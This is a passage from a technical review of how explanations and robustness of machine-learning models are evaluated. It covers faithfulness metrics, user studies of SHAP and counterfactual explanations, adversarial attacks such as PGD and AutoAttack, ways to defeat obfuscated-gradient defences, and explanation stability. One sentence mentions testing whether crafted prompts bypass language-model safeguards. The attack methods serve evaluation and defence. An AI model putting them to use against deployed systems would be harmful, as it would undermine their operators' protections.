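For other kinds of data, an evaluator can test several replacements and keep the least disruptive. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) did this in *DocXEval* for models that read scanned documents. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random and measured how far each model's performance fell. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so a larger fall probably means that the replacement made the input stranger. For one model, the least disruptive replacements were a special "mask" symbol for words and an average image for the picture. However, a replacement may also do little damage because it leaves some of the information in place.

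### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features, so doubling every number in an attribution leaves both scores unchanged. Infidelity tests the numbers themselves. In the version that Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, use, the evaluator changes the input x by a small random amount e, multiplies e by the attribution g to predict how much the output f will change, and compares this with the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared error over many such changes:

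$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(e^{\top}g - (f(x)-f(x-e))\big)^2\Big]$$

For f = 3a + 2b + c, the attribution (3, 2, 1) predicts every change exactly. Here is how it compares with two faulty attributions when the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Attribution for a, b, c | Fault | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | None | 0.39 | 0 |
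| 6, 4, 2 | Twice too large | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Wrong order | 0.61 | 0.08 |

Deletion ranks the doubled attribution above the reversed one, and infidelity ranks it below. Deletion is the more relevant test for a refused applicant who wants to know the main reason, because they need the features in the right order. Someone who uses the attribution to estimate how far the risk would fall also needs the right sizes, which infidelity checks.

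Rescaling a heatmap before scoring it can distort its infidelity. Kowsar and colleagues rescale every heatmap to run from 0 to 1. In the example, this would turn the exact attribution into (1, 0.5, 0) and raise its infidelity from 0 to 0.07, even though the explanation method made no error.

Small random changes also test the model only on inputs close to the original. If a loan is already so long that small changes in its length barely affect the model's output, the gradient for length is near zero. That gradient would score well on infidelity even if the length caused the refusal.

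### Sparsity and overlap

Sparsity metrics reward explanations that concentrate on a few features, on the assumption that people find these easier to follow. A common one is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With the n attributions sorted by absolute size from smallest to largest, it is:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,|g_{(i)}|}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_{(i)}|}$$

The attribution (3, 2, 1) has a Gini index of 0.22. The index would be 0 if all three numbers were equal and 0.67, the maximum for three features, if one feature had all the attribution. The calculation doesn't involve the model, so a heatmap that puts all its weight on one arbitrary pixel gets the best possible score. Sparsity is therefore worth comparing only among explanations that have passed a faithfulness test.

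Overlap metrics compare an explanation with a region an expert has marked. Suppose a radiologist marks 100 pixels of a scan as a nodule, and 60 of the heatmap's 100 strongest pixels fall inside the mark. One common measure divides the shared area by the combined area, which gives 60/140, or 0.43. Another, the Dice coefficient, divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas, which gives 120/200, or 0.60.

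*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explainable AI in medical imaging, reports that heatmaps made with Grad-CAM++ overlapped with radiologists' marks by 73% in studies of lung nodules, compared with 41% for the older Grad-CAM. The review rightly classes this as evidence of plausibility, because the marks record where a radiologist would look, and the model may use something else. If a network detects pneumonia from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, a faithful heatmap highlights the label and doesn't overlap with the marked lung, while an unfaithful heatmap that highlights the lung scores well and hides the problem. Dembinsky and colleagues add that highlighting the centre of every image can earn a good overlap score.

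Overlap can test faithfulness if the researcher first establishes where the information the model needs is. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes this approach with brain scans from 45,760 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The researchers treated a brain region as the right answer only after showing that a prediction depended on it. Few evaluators can do this with a deployed system, where the purpose of the explanation is usually to find out what the model relies on.

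### How far the metrics agree

Of the 41 groups of metrics in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, 18 directly measure faithfulness. An evaluator's choice among them matters if they rank explanation methods differently.

Saifullah and colleagues checked this with 13 explanation methods, four models and eight sets of documents. They ranked the methods by each of nine faithfulness metrics and measured how closely the rankings correlated. Five of the metrics agreed strongly with one another and a sixth agreed moderately, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65. A seventh correlated only weakly with one other metric. The remaining two, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with any other metric.

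The researchers traced both failures to the metrics. Monotonicity requires the model's output to move in one direction at every step, and a single small reversal gives a score of 0, which most explanations received. Infidelity scores were almost identical for most methods, so the metric could not distinguish between them.

The agreement among the other metrics is less reassuring than it looks, because they filled in removed features with the same replacements. If those replacements create strange inputs, all the metrics can be wrong together. The test may also have favoured Occlusion, which the researchers judged the most faithful method overall. Occlusion covers parts of the input and records how the output changes, much as most of the faithfulness metrics do, and it used the same replacements.

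Agreement was weaker in other benchmarks. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) cites one, M4, in which widely used faithfulness metrics often correlated weakly and could rank methods in contradictory ways. Kowsar and colleagues found that rankings also depend on the data. With the same type of network, Grad-CAM ranked 2.67 on average among 11 methods on everyday photographs and 7.78 on CT scans.

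Averaging several metrics doesn't solve the problem. In one of Kowsar and colleagues' comparisons, two methods tied with an average rank of 3.33, even though small changes to the input altered one method's heatmaps almost three times as much as the other's. The researchers scored only images that the network had classified correctly. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it leaves out the model's mistakes, which are the cases where a person most needs an explanation.

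### How to check a metric against people

A metric can stand in for people only if explanations with better scores also turn out to help people more. An evaluator can test this in five steps:

1. Choose the outcome that the metric should predict, such as the number of model errors that loan officers catch, and recruit the people who will use the system.
2. Collect explanations with a wide range of scores, and show them all in the same display so that only their content differs.
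3. Give people the task, with some cases unexplained for comparison, and check that the results are consistent enough for any metric to predict.
4. Estimate how strongly the scores predict the outcome, allowing for the difficulty of each case and the skill of each person.
5. Repeat the test on new explanations, preferably from another dataset.

The third step matters because noise in the human results limits how strongly any metric can correlate with them. If only half of the variation in average ratings reflects real differences between explanations, even a perfect metric will correlate with the ratings at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71.

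For the fourth step, the sample size that matters most is the number of explanations, since a thousand opinions about ten explanations still provide only ten points on the graph. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% level, the evaluator needs approximately

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2$$

explanations. That is 29 for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for a correlation of 0.3.

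A detectable correlation between scores and usefulness may still be too weak to use. Suppose an evaluator picks whichever of two explanations scores better. If scores and usefulness both follow a bell curve and have correlation r, the chance of picking the more useful explanation is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. With r = 0.3 this is 60%, not much better than tossing a coin. It is 67% with r = 0.5 and 86% with r = 0.9.

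Three studies published in 2026 carried out checks of this kind, each with a different standard of comparison.

### Fraud analysts and eight kinds of SHAP

A SHAP value depends on how the method represents an absent feature. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of doing this. They trained neural networks to estimate the SHAP values for all eight, so that differences in software would not affect the comparison.

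In the study, 37 people made 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets: one of real card payments and four public ones on credit, home loans, income and health in pregnancy. For each case, the reviewer saw the model's risk score. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values and short sentences based on them. The reviewer then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

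The table gives the results as odds ratios. A confidence figure of 1.50, for example, means that the odds of a higher confidence rating were 50% greater with the explanation than without one. The baseline for accuracy is also no explanation, but the baseline for clarity is the average explanation.

| What replaces an absent feature | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
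|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| The feature's average | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Any value in its range, equally likely | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values taken together from a real case | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Values taken separately from real cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
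| Values that would change the output | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Values from cases with chosen outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

None of the eight explanations significantly changed accuracy. Confidence was higher with each of them than without explanations, but the increase was large and clear for only three: the feature's average, values from similar cases, and values that would change the output.

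A developer choosing by deletion score would have picked the method people found most confusing, and one choosing by insertion score would have picked the second most confusing. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed individual cases, allowing for difficulty and experience, they found no metric that was positively associated with clarity or confidence. More concentrated explanations were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the assumption behind sparsity metrics.

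Part of this mismatch may come from the display, because reviewers saw only the top four features while the metrics scored the whole attribution, which had 54 features for the card payments. Two attributions can differ greatly in sparsity and still produce similar bar charts.

The finding of no improvement in accuracy is also uncertain. For the method with the highest estimate, the 95% confidence interval on the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time without help, that range corresponds to an accuracy between 76% and 87% with help. Because no method clearly changed accuracy, the study could not show whether any metric predicts it, so the finding that metrics fail applies only to what people felt about the explanations.

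Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to look for this bias, but to establish it, a study would have to show that explanations made people follow the model more often when it was wrong.

The neural networks that estimated the SHAP values were also less accurate for two of the three methods that clearly raised confidence. They identified the correct top feature 63% of the time for values from similar cases and 53% for values that would change the output, compared with 80% to 90% for the other six methods. Estimation errors may therefore explain part of the extra confidence.

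Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, but their finding that explanations don't help analysts has no obvious marketing value for the company. The payment data are private, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the study, though the researchers have published the measurements from all the reviews. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, so the study gives weak evidence about experts.

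### Counterfactuals and what people think of them

Liedeker and colleagues tested seven metrics for counterfactual explanations. The metrics measure, among other things, how many features change, how far they change, how closely the altered case resembles real ones, and whether the changed features are those with the largest SHAP values. The explanations were for predictions of whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, and whether a patient has heart disease.

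The researchers grouped the explanations by their metric values and sampled from every group to get a wide range of scores. This gave them 85 explanations. They recruited 167 people online to rate 12 each, so every explanation had about 24 sets of ratings. Participants were asked whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Answers to the five questions were so closely related that the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

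Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with this quality score (0.31). The trust score measures how much closer the altered case lies to its new class than to any other. The other six correlations were all smaller than 0.1, which, with 85 explanations, makes a true correlation much above 0.3 unlikely for any of those metrics.

Pooling the datasets hides opposite patterns in the results. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings, with values between −0.38 and −0.64. For weight categories, most correlations were positive, with some between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart disease, none was significant. The researchers conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for weight.

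The direction of these preferences is uncertain. On the questionnaire, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", so a negative correlation with the number of changes would mean that people liked more changes, unless the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis, which the paper does not mention. Either way, a metric whose correlation with ratings changes sign between datasets can't serve as a general substitute for them.

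Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics, using five kinds of statistical model. They tested each model on explanations it had not been fitted to. Even the best kind, a random forest, did worse on average than guessing the mean rating. Its best result for satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations used three metrics and accounted for 33% of the variation, but this was the highest of 127 attempts. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, a model with seven inputs was likely to fail even if the metrics contained some useful information. The study is therefore better evidence against a strong, simple link than against a moderate or complicated one.

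All the explanations came from a single method that already searches for small and realistic changes, so they may have varied too little in those qualities for people to notice. Dembinsky and colleagues warn of a related problem, that a metric may stop being a reliable check once a method has optimised for it. The method used here found no counterfactual for more than half of the test cases, so someone using such a system would often receive no explanation. Neither the seven metrics nor the ratings took that into account.

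The study measured how people rated the explanations, but the retirement experiment by Shymanski and colleagues showed that people can be equally satisfied with useful and empty ones. So a metric that predicted these ratings perfectly would still need to be tested against what people can do with the explanations.

### Brain scans and clinical evidence

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) compares seven metrics with medical evidence. The researchers trained several types of neural network on two tasks, using brain scans from UK Biobank and from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. They made heatmaps with eight attribution methods and checked whether heatmaps with better scores agreed more closely with maps of where brain tissue differs between groups of people, known associations with the volumes of brain regions, and the judgement of expert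 radiologists.

Many widely used metrics had almost no correlation with this evidence. Often a metric's value depended more on the type of network than on the quality of the explanation. Only one metric, which the paper calls "Robustness", did consistently well. It measures whether the heatmap stays the same when the researcher retrains the network from a different random starting point, so it tests the stability of the explanation rather than the robustness of the model.

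This kind of stability would plausibly agree with medical evidence. If a disease shrinks a particular part of the brain, networks with different starting points should all learn to use that part, so their heatmaps should agree. A pattern that appears in only one network is more likely to be an accident of its training, but the network's predictions may still depend on it. If they do, a heatmap that shows the pattern is faithful to that network, even though it is unstable across training runs and disagrees with the anatomy.

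Agreement with group maps can also be misleading. *Latent Space Projections and Atlases* (2025) notes that neighbouring points in a brain scan tend to have similar values, so two maps can have a correlation of around 0.5 even when they share little anatomy. The paper recommends measuring overlap as well, for example with the Dice coefficient. Maps of group differences may also miss what is unusual about an individual patient.

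### Why the fraud and brain studies can both be right

The fraud study found no metric that predicted people's reactions, while the brain study found one that agreed with clinical evidence. These results are compatible because the studies compared their metrics with different things. In the fraud study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether explanations with better scores were clearer to reviewers or made them more confident. The brain study tested whether heatmaps with better scores were more consistent with medical knowledge of the brain. Radiologists took part only as judges of the heatmaps, so their verdict is evidence of plausibility.

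A heatmap can pass the medical test without being useful to a doctor. If it correctly highlights a shrunken hippocampus, a region involved in memory, a neurologist who had already seen the shrinkage learns nothing new. A heatmap that highlights a scanner artefact doesn't match the anatomy, but it could stop the neurologist from accepting a wrong diagnosis.

The studies also tested different kinds of stability. The fraud study measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It did not retrain its models and compare the explanations, so its negative result is not evidence about the metric that succeeded on brain scans. The success on brain scans also doesn't show that stable explanations would help fraud analysts, who have nothing like a known anatomy to check explanations against.

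### When a score can replace a user study

A proxy metric can replace a user study if earlier research has shown that it predicts the outcome the evaluator cares about, for the same kind of user, task, explanation and display. The outcome should be something people do, such as catching errors, because ratings don't reliably reflect what people do. The prediction must also be accurate enough for the decision. A correlation of 0.3 is too weak to choose between two similar methods, though it might help to shorten a long list of candidates. If a developer has since tuned the explanations to improve the score, the earlier research no longer applies and the evaluator needs to test with people again.

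None of the three studies meets this standard, since none showed that a metric predicts how well people perform. Until a metric passes such a test, it is best used to reject bad explanations before researchers spend money on participants. Baer and colleagues' results support using faithfulness this way, because people learned almost nothing from heatmaps that were only 70% correct. User studies also can't replace faithfulness metrics, because people can't tell by looking at an explanation whether it matches the model.

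Suppose a lender has shown that deletion scores predict how many errors its loan officers catch when explanations are presented in a particular bar chart. It can then use deletion scores to check the explanations each time it retrains the model. If it replaces the bar chart with text, or starts sending the explanations to applicants, it needs a new study.

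## Testing whether the model is robust

User studies and faithfulness metrics evaluate explanations without testing whether the model's output is robust. Even a faithful explanation is less useful if a slightly different input would have produced a different output. To test robustness, an evaluator changes the model's inputs and counts how many predictions stay correct. The result depends on which changes the evaluator tries, how large they are and which score the evaluator reports.

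### Which changes to test

Worst-case perturbations are small changes to the input, deliberately chosen to make the model fail. They matter most where people, such as makers of phishing links, gain from fooling the model. Noise and corruption, such as fog in a photograph or errors from a badly adjusted scanner, occur without anyone intending harm. The data can also shift as a whole, for example when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's patients, or a lender uses last year's model on this year's applicants.

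A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports that most neural networks misclassify an image only when random noise is very strong, but that a tiny, well-chosen perturbation can make them misclassify virtually any image. The linear model with 1,000 features from the first section shows why. Shifting every feature by 0.1 in the worst direction changes the score by 0.001 per feature, or 1 in total. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.03 (√1000 × 0.001).

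### How large a change to allow

A *threat model* defines which changes the evaluator allows. For images, it usually includes a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget, ε, which limits that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single feature, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

Suppose a linear model has the weights (3, −4), approves any applicant with a score above 0, and gives one applicant 0.6. With a budget of 0.1, the verdict on its robustness depends on the norm:

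| Norm | Largest fall in the score | Lowest score | Decision flips? | Smallest change that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 | −0.1 | Yes | 0.086 |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5 | 0.1 | No | 0.12 |
| ℓ1 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.2 | No | 0.15 |

Under ℓ∞, the worst change lowers the first feature by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. That change has a Euclidean length of 0.14, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget. The worst change within the ℓ2 budget is (−0.06, 0.08), which lowers the score by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. The last column gives the distance to the decision boundary, an alternative measure of robustness that needs no budget. For a refused applicant, this distance is also the size of the smallest change that would get them approved.

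The norm matters just as much for real networks. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values per image. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by about 3% of its range, for a total change of up to 96. One network keeps 59.5% accuracy under that budget, but in *Mind the box* (2021) it kept only 8.3% under an ℓ1 budget of 12, which allows a much smaller total change but lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap between norms of 23.5 percentage points across ten CIFAR-10 models.

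### Which score to report

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the worst change the evaluator could find. Certified accuracy counts only inputs for which a proof rules out every harmful change within the budget. An input's certified radius is the largest budget for which the evaluator has such a proof. For corrupted or shifted data, the score is accuracy on that data.

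Some researchers instead report the attack success rate, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines as the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack causes the model to misclassify. This measure can make an inaccurate model look better than it is. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack changes 30 of those 90 to errors, the success rate is 33% and robust accuracy is 60%. If another model classifies only 50 correctly and the attack changes 15 of those to errors, the success rate falls to 30%, but robust accuracy is also lower, at 35%.

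### Searching for the worst change

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the model's loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

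Here θ stands for the model's weights. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each feature increases the loss. The software moves every feature by a step of size α in the direction that increases the loss. If a step takes a feature outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the edge. In the linear example, with a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.025, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.425, 0.25, 0.075 and −0.1. Further steps change nothing, because both features have reached the edge of the budget.

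A neural network's loss is curved, so the search can stop at a change that is not the worst. Evaluators therefore repeat the search from several random starting points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used three random starts, took 20 steps from each, with every step a quarter of the budget, and kept the worst result for each image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on some images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better. A PGD result is an upper limit on true robustness, since a better attack might succeed where PGD failed.

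### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD to make models more robust. They described adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the perturbation δ, within the allowed set S, that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the perturbed inputs. In practice, the software attacks each batch of training images with PGD, updates the weights using the perturbed images and repeats. This takes a lot of computation, since a 20-step attack adds 20 gradient calculations to each update.

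Adversarial training has held up well. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and their model still scores 44% on a stronger, standardised test. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the protection does not carry over from the threat model used in training to others.

### How tests overstate robustness

The simplest cause of overestimated robustness is a weak attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares 100-step PGD with AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Eleven of these models were 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate under PGD than under AutoAttack. The choice of attack can also change how models rank. One model was more accurate than another under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but less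 accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%), though the second difference is only 7 of the 1,000 test images.

A model can also hide the gradients that an attack needs. PGD would find no failures in the random forest that refused the German loan, because the forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, but this doesn't make the forest robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

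Their attacks worked around the obstacle. Some defences clean up an image with a filter that has no usable gradient before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues ran the filter as normal but calculated the gradient as if it had returned the image unchanged, which is nearly true. When a defence changed images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random changes. They also list five signs that a test is failing in this way:

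- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that ignores gradients does better than one that uses them.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds failures where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

An evaluator who sees any of these signs should distrust the robust accuracy, but the absence of all five proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

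A budget chosen without regard to the model's use may be so small that the test misses changes that occur in practice, or so large that every model fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared image models using weaker attacks than AutoAttack, because AutoAttack reduced nearly all the ordinarily trained ones to below 10% accuracy. Plotting accuracy at several budgets avoids relying on a single choice. Robustness also depends on the rest of the system. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), a simple detector caught most of the images that AutoAttack had altered, so such an attack would rarely succeed against a system that included the detector.

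### What attack suites and certificates add

AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the evaluator. Two are versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and one uses only the model's outputs, so hidden gradients don't stop it. The model counts as robust on an input only if all four attacks fail. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it in 49 cases. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but one case, and more than 10 points lower in 13.

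Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use AutoAttack for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image models. They generally exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because these features often block attacks without making a model more robust. They also accept results from *adaptive attacks*, which researchers design for one defence.

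These attacks still find errors. Adding a component called MeanSparse to the leading CIFAR-10 model seemed to raise its robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an adaptive attack lowered this to 73.1%, slightly below the original model's figure. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that add extra "dummy" classes to the model. AutoAttack overstates the robustness of these models because it pushes inputs into the dummy classes, where they don't count as errors.

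A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every change within the budget, including those that no attack has tried. For the linear model, the exact certified radius in the ℓ2 norm is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.6/5 = 0.12. For a neural network, a verifier calculates limits on how far the output can move. *Randomised smoothing* instead classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, the certified ℓ2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this is 0.32.

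*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. For one verified CIFAR-10 model from 2020 on RobustBench, these figures are 32.2% and 32.6%, which puts its robust accuracy within a range of 0.4 percentage points. But the model classifies only 44.7% of unchanged images correctly, while the leading adversarially trained model classifies 73.7% correctly under attack. A certificate also covers only its own threat model, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the radii certified by randomised smoothing are typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

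### Corruption and data from elsewhere

Adversarial training can make a model less accurate on images with ordinary corruption, such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The normally trained model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog may be far more common than attacks for a model used in self-driving cars. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, so an evaluator should report each kind separately.

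To test for a shift, the evaluator needs data from a hospital or year that the developer did not use in training. For example, the pneumonia network that relies on one hospital's printed label could do well on every scan from that hospital, even with added noise, but fail at a hospital that prints a different label. Accuracy may also fall because the second hospital's cases are harder. If there is enough data, the evaluator can train a comparison model on the second hospital's scans to see what accuracy is achievable there.

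### Loan applications and text

Faint noise doesn't change what a photograph shows, so the correct label stays the same. In tabular data, changing an input can change the correct label. Halving the length of a loan, for example, may lower the risk, and a model that changes its decision for that reason is not fragile. The features also have different units, and some can't change independently, such as age and years in work. The evaluator therefore has to define the allowed changes for each feature. For the German loan, these might be a rounding error in the account balance or a one-month change in the loan's length.

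Such a list can be short enough to check completely. If four features can each take five values, there are 5⁴ = 625 versions of the application. Running all of them through the model proves as much about those changes as a certificate would, and it works for a random forest because it needs no gradients.

Text has no natural equivalent of ε either. Evaluators use edits that should preserve the meaning, such as typos or paraphrases, and have to check that the meaning hasn't changed. For language models that answer open-ended requests, an evaluator may also test whether a crafted prompt can bypass the model's safeguards. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) explains that these tests, too, overestimate robustness unless the attacks adapt to the defence.

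### Robust accuracy in 2026 and its cost

These are the leading results on RobustBench in 2026. The last column comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared the clean accuracy of the site's robust models with published figures for ordinary models. The column includes only pairs of models with exactly the same architecture.

| Test set and budget | Clean accuracy of the leading model | Its robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy across robust models (points) |
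|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% | 8.5 |

Ordinary models on the same leaderboard have a robust accuracy of 0%. The leaderboard is incomplete, since its newest models date from 2024 and it omits a model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) that beat the previous ℓ∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points.

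The loss in clean accuracy is easy to miss. The leading robust ImageNet model has a higher clean accuracy than the leaderboard's ordinary model, 78.6% against 76.5%, but only because it uses a larger and newer architecture. Bunzel's averages are better estimates of this loss, although the ordinary and robust models may differ in their training methods and data. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model comes within about a percentage point of the ordinary model's clean accuracy, but it uses a much larger network and 300 million synthetic images. The loss remains large for small networks. For example, a 2025 method that *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses for comparison reaches 82.3% clean accuracy and 50.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

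*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* reports that adversarial training widens the differences in accuracy between classes, so a small average drop in accuracy may hide a large drop for a rare disease. Comparisons of explanations from robust and ordinary models should therefore include both models' clean accuracy, overall and by class. A fracture detector with clearer heatmaps may still be the worse choice if it misses more fractures.

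## Testing whether the explanation is stable

A model can keep the right label under every change an evaluator tries, while the explanation shown with that label changes completely. Stability tests keep the prediction the same, or nearly so, and measure how far the explanation moves. The evaluator can vary four things:

| What the evaluator changes | What stays the same | What a large change in the explanation may mean |
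|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Model, method and predicted label | Similar applicants get different reasons |
| The random start of training | Data and type of model | The reasons depend on an accident of training |
| The method's settings or random draws | Model and input | The reasons depend on a choice the reader never sees |
| The explanation method | Model and input | The methods measure different things, or at least one is wrong |

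### Small changes to the input

Suppose a loan applicant's attributions for loan length, account balance and credit history are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A small correction to the application leaves the decision unchanged but changes the attributions to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The distance between the two explanations is √(0.1² + 0² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. Stability metrics differ mainly in what they compare this distance with.

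Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compare it with the change in the input. Their local Lipschitz ratio for the explanation e(x) of an input x is the largest value that the evaluator can find among inputs x′ within a radius r:

$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|e(x')-e(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

If the correction moved the input by 0.05, the ratio for this pair is 0.14/0.05 = 2.8. No value is ideal in itself, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the ratio only to compare methods. For categorical data, where a tiny change makes no sense, they compare each case with its nearest neighbours in the test set.

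Maximum sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leaves out the division:

$$S_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|e(x')-e(x)\|$$

For this pair, the sensitivity is 0.14. The two metrics behave very differently where an explanation jumps, as it can when a loan application crosses a threshold in a decision tree. If two applications on either side of the threshold are 0.05 apart, a jump of 0.14 gives a ratio of 2.8. If they are 0.0005 apart, the ratio rises to about 280, but the sensitivity is still 0.14.

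Both metrics require a search for the worst case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser limited to 200 explanations per input, or 40 for the slower methods LIME and SHAP. Random sampling is simpler but can miss small unstable regions. If the explanation changes sharply in only 1% of the neighbourhood, 50 random samples will all miss that region 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The maximum found by sampling is therefore a lower bound on the true instability.

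Average and worst-case scores can also rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose one method's explanation moves by 0.1 under each of 100 changes, while another's moves by 0.02 under 99 of them and by 0.9 under the last. The second has a better average (about 0.03 against 0.1) but a worse maximum (0.9 against 0.1). The average is more relevant to accidental noise, and the maximum to deliberate manipulation. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, use a measure that falls between the two, based on how probable it is that similar inputs get similar explanations.

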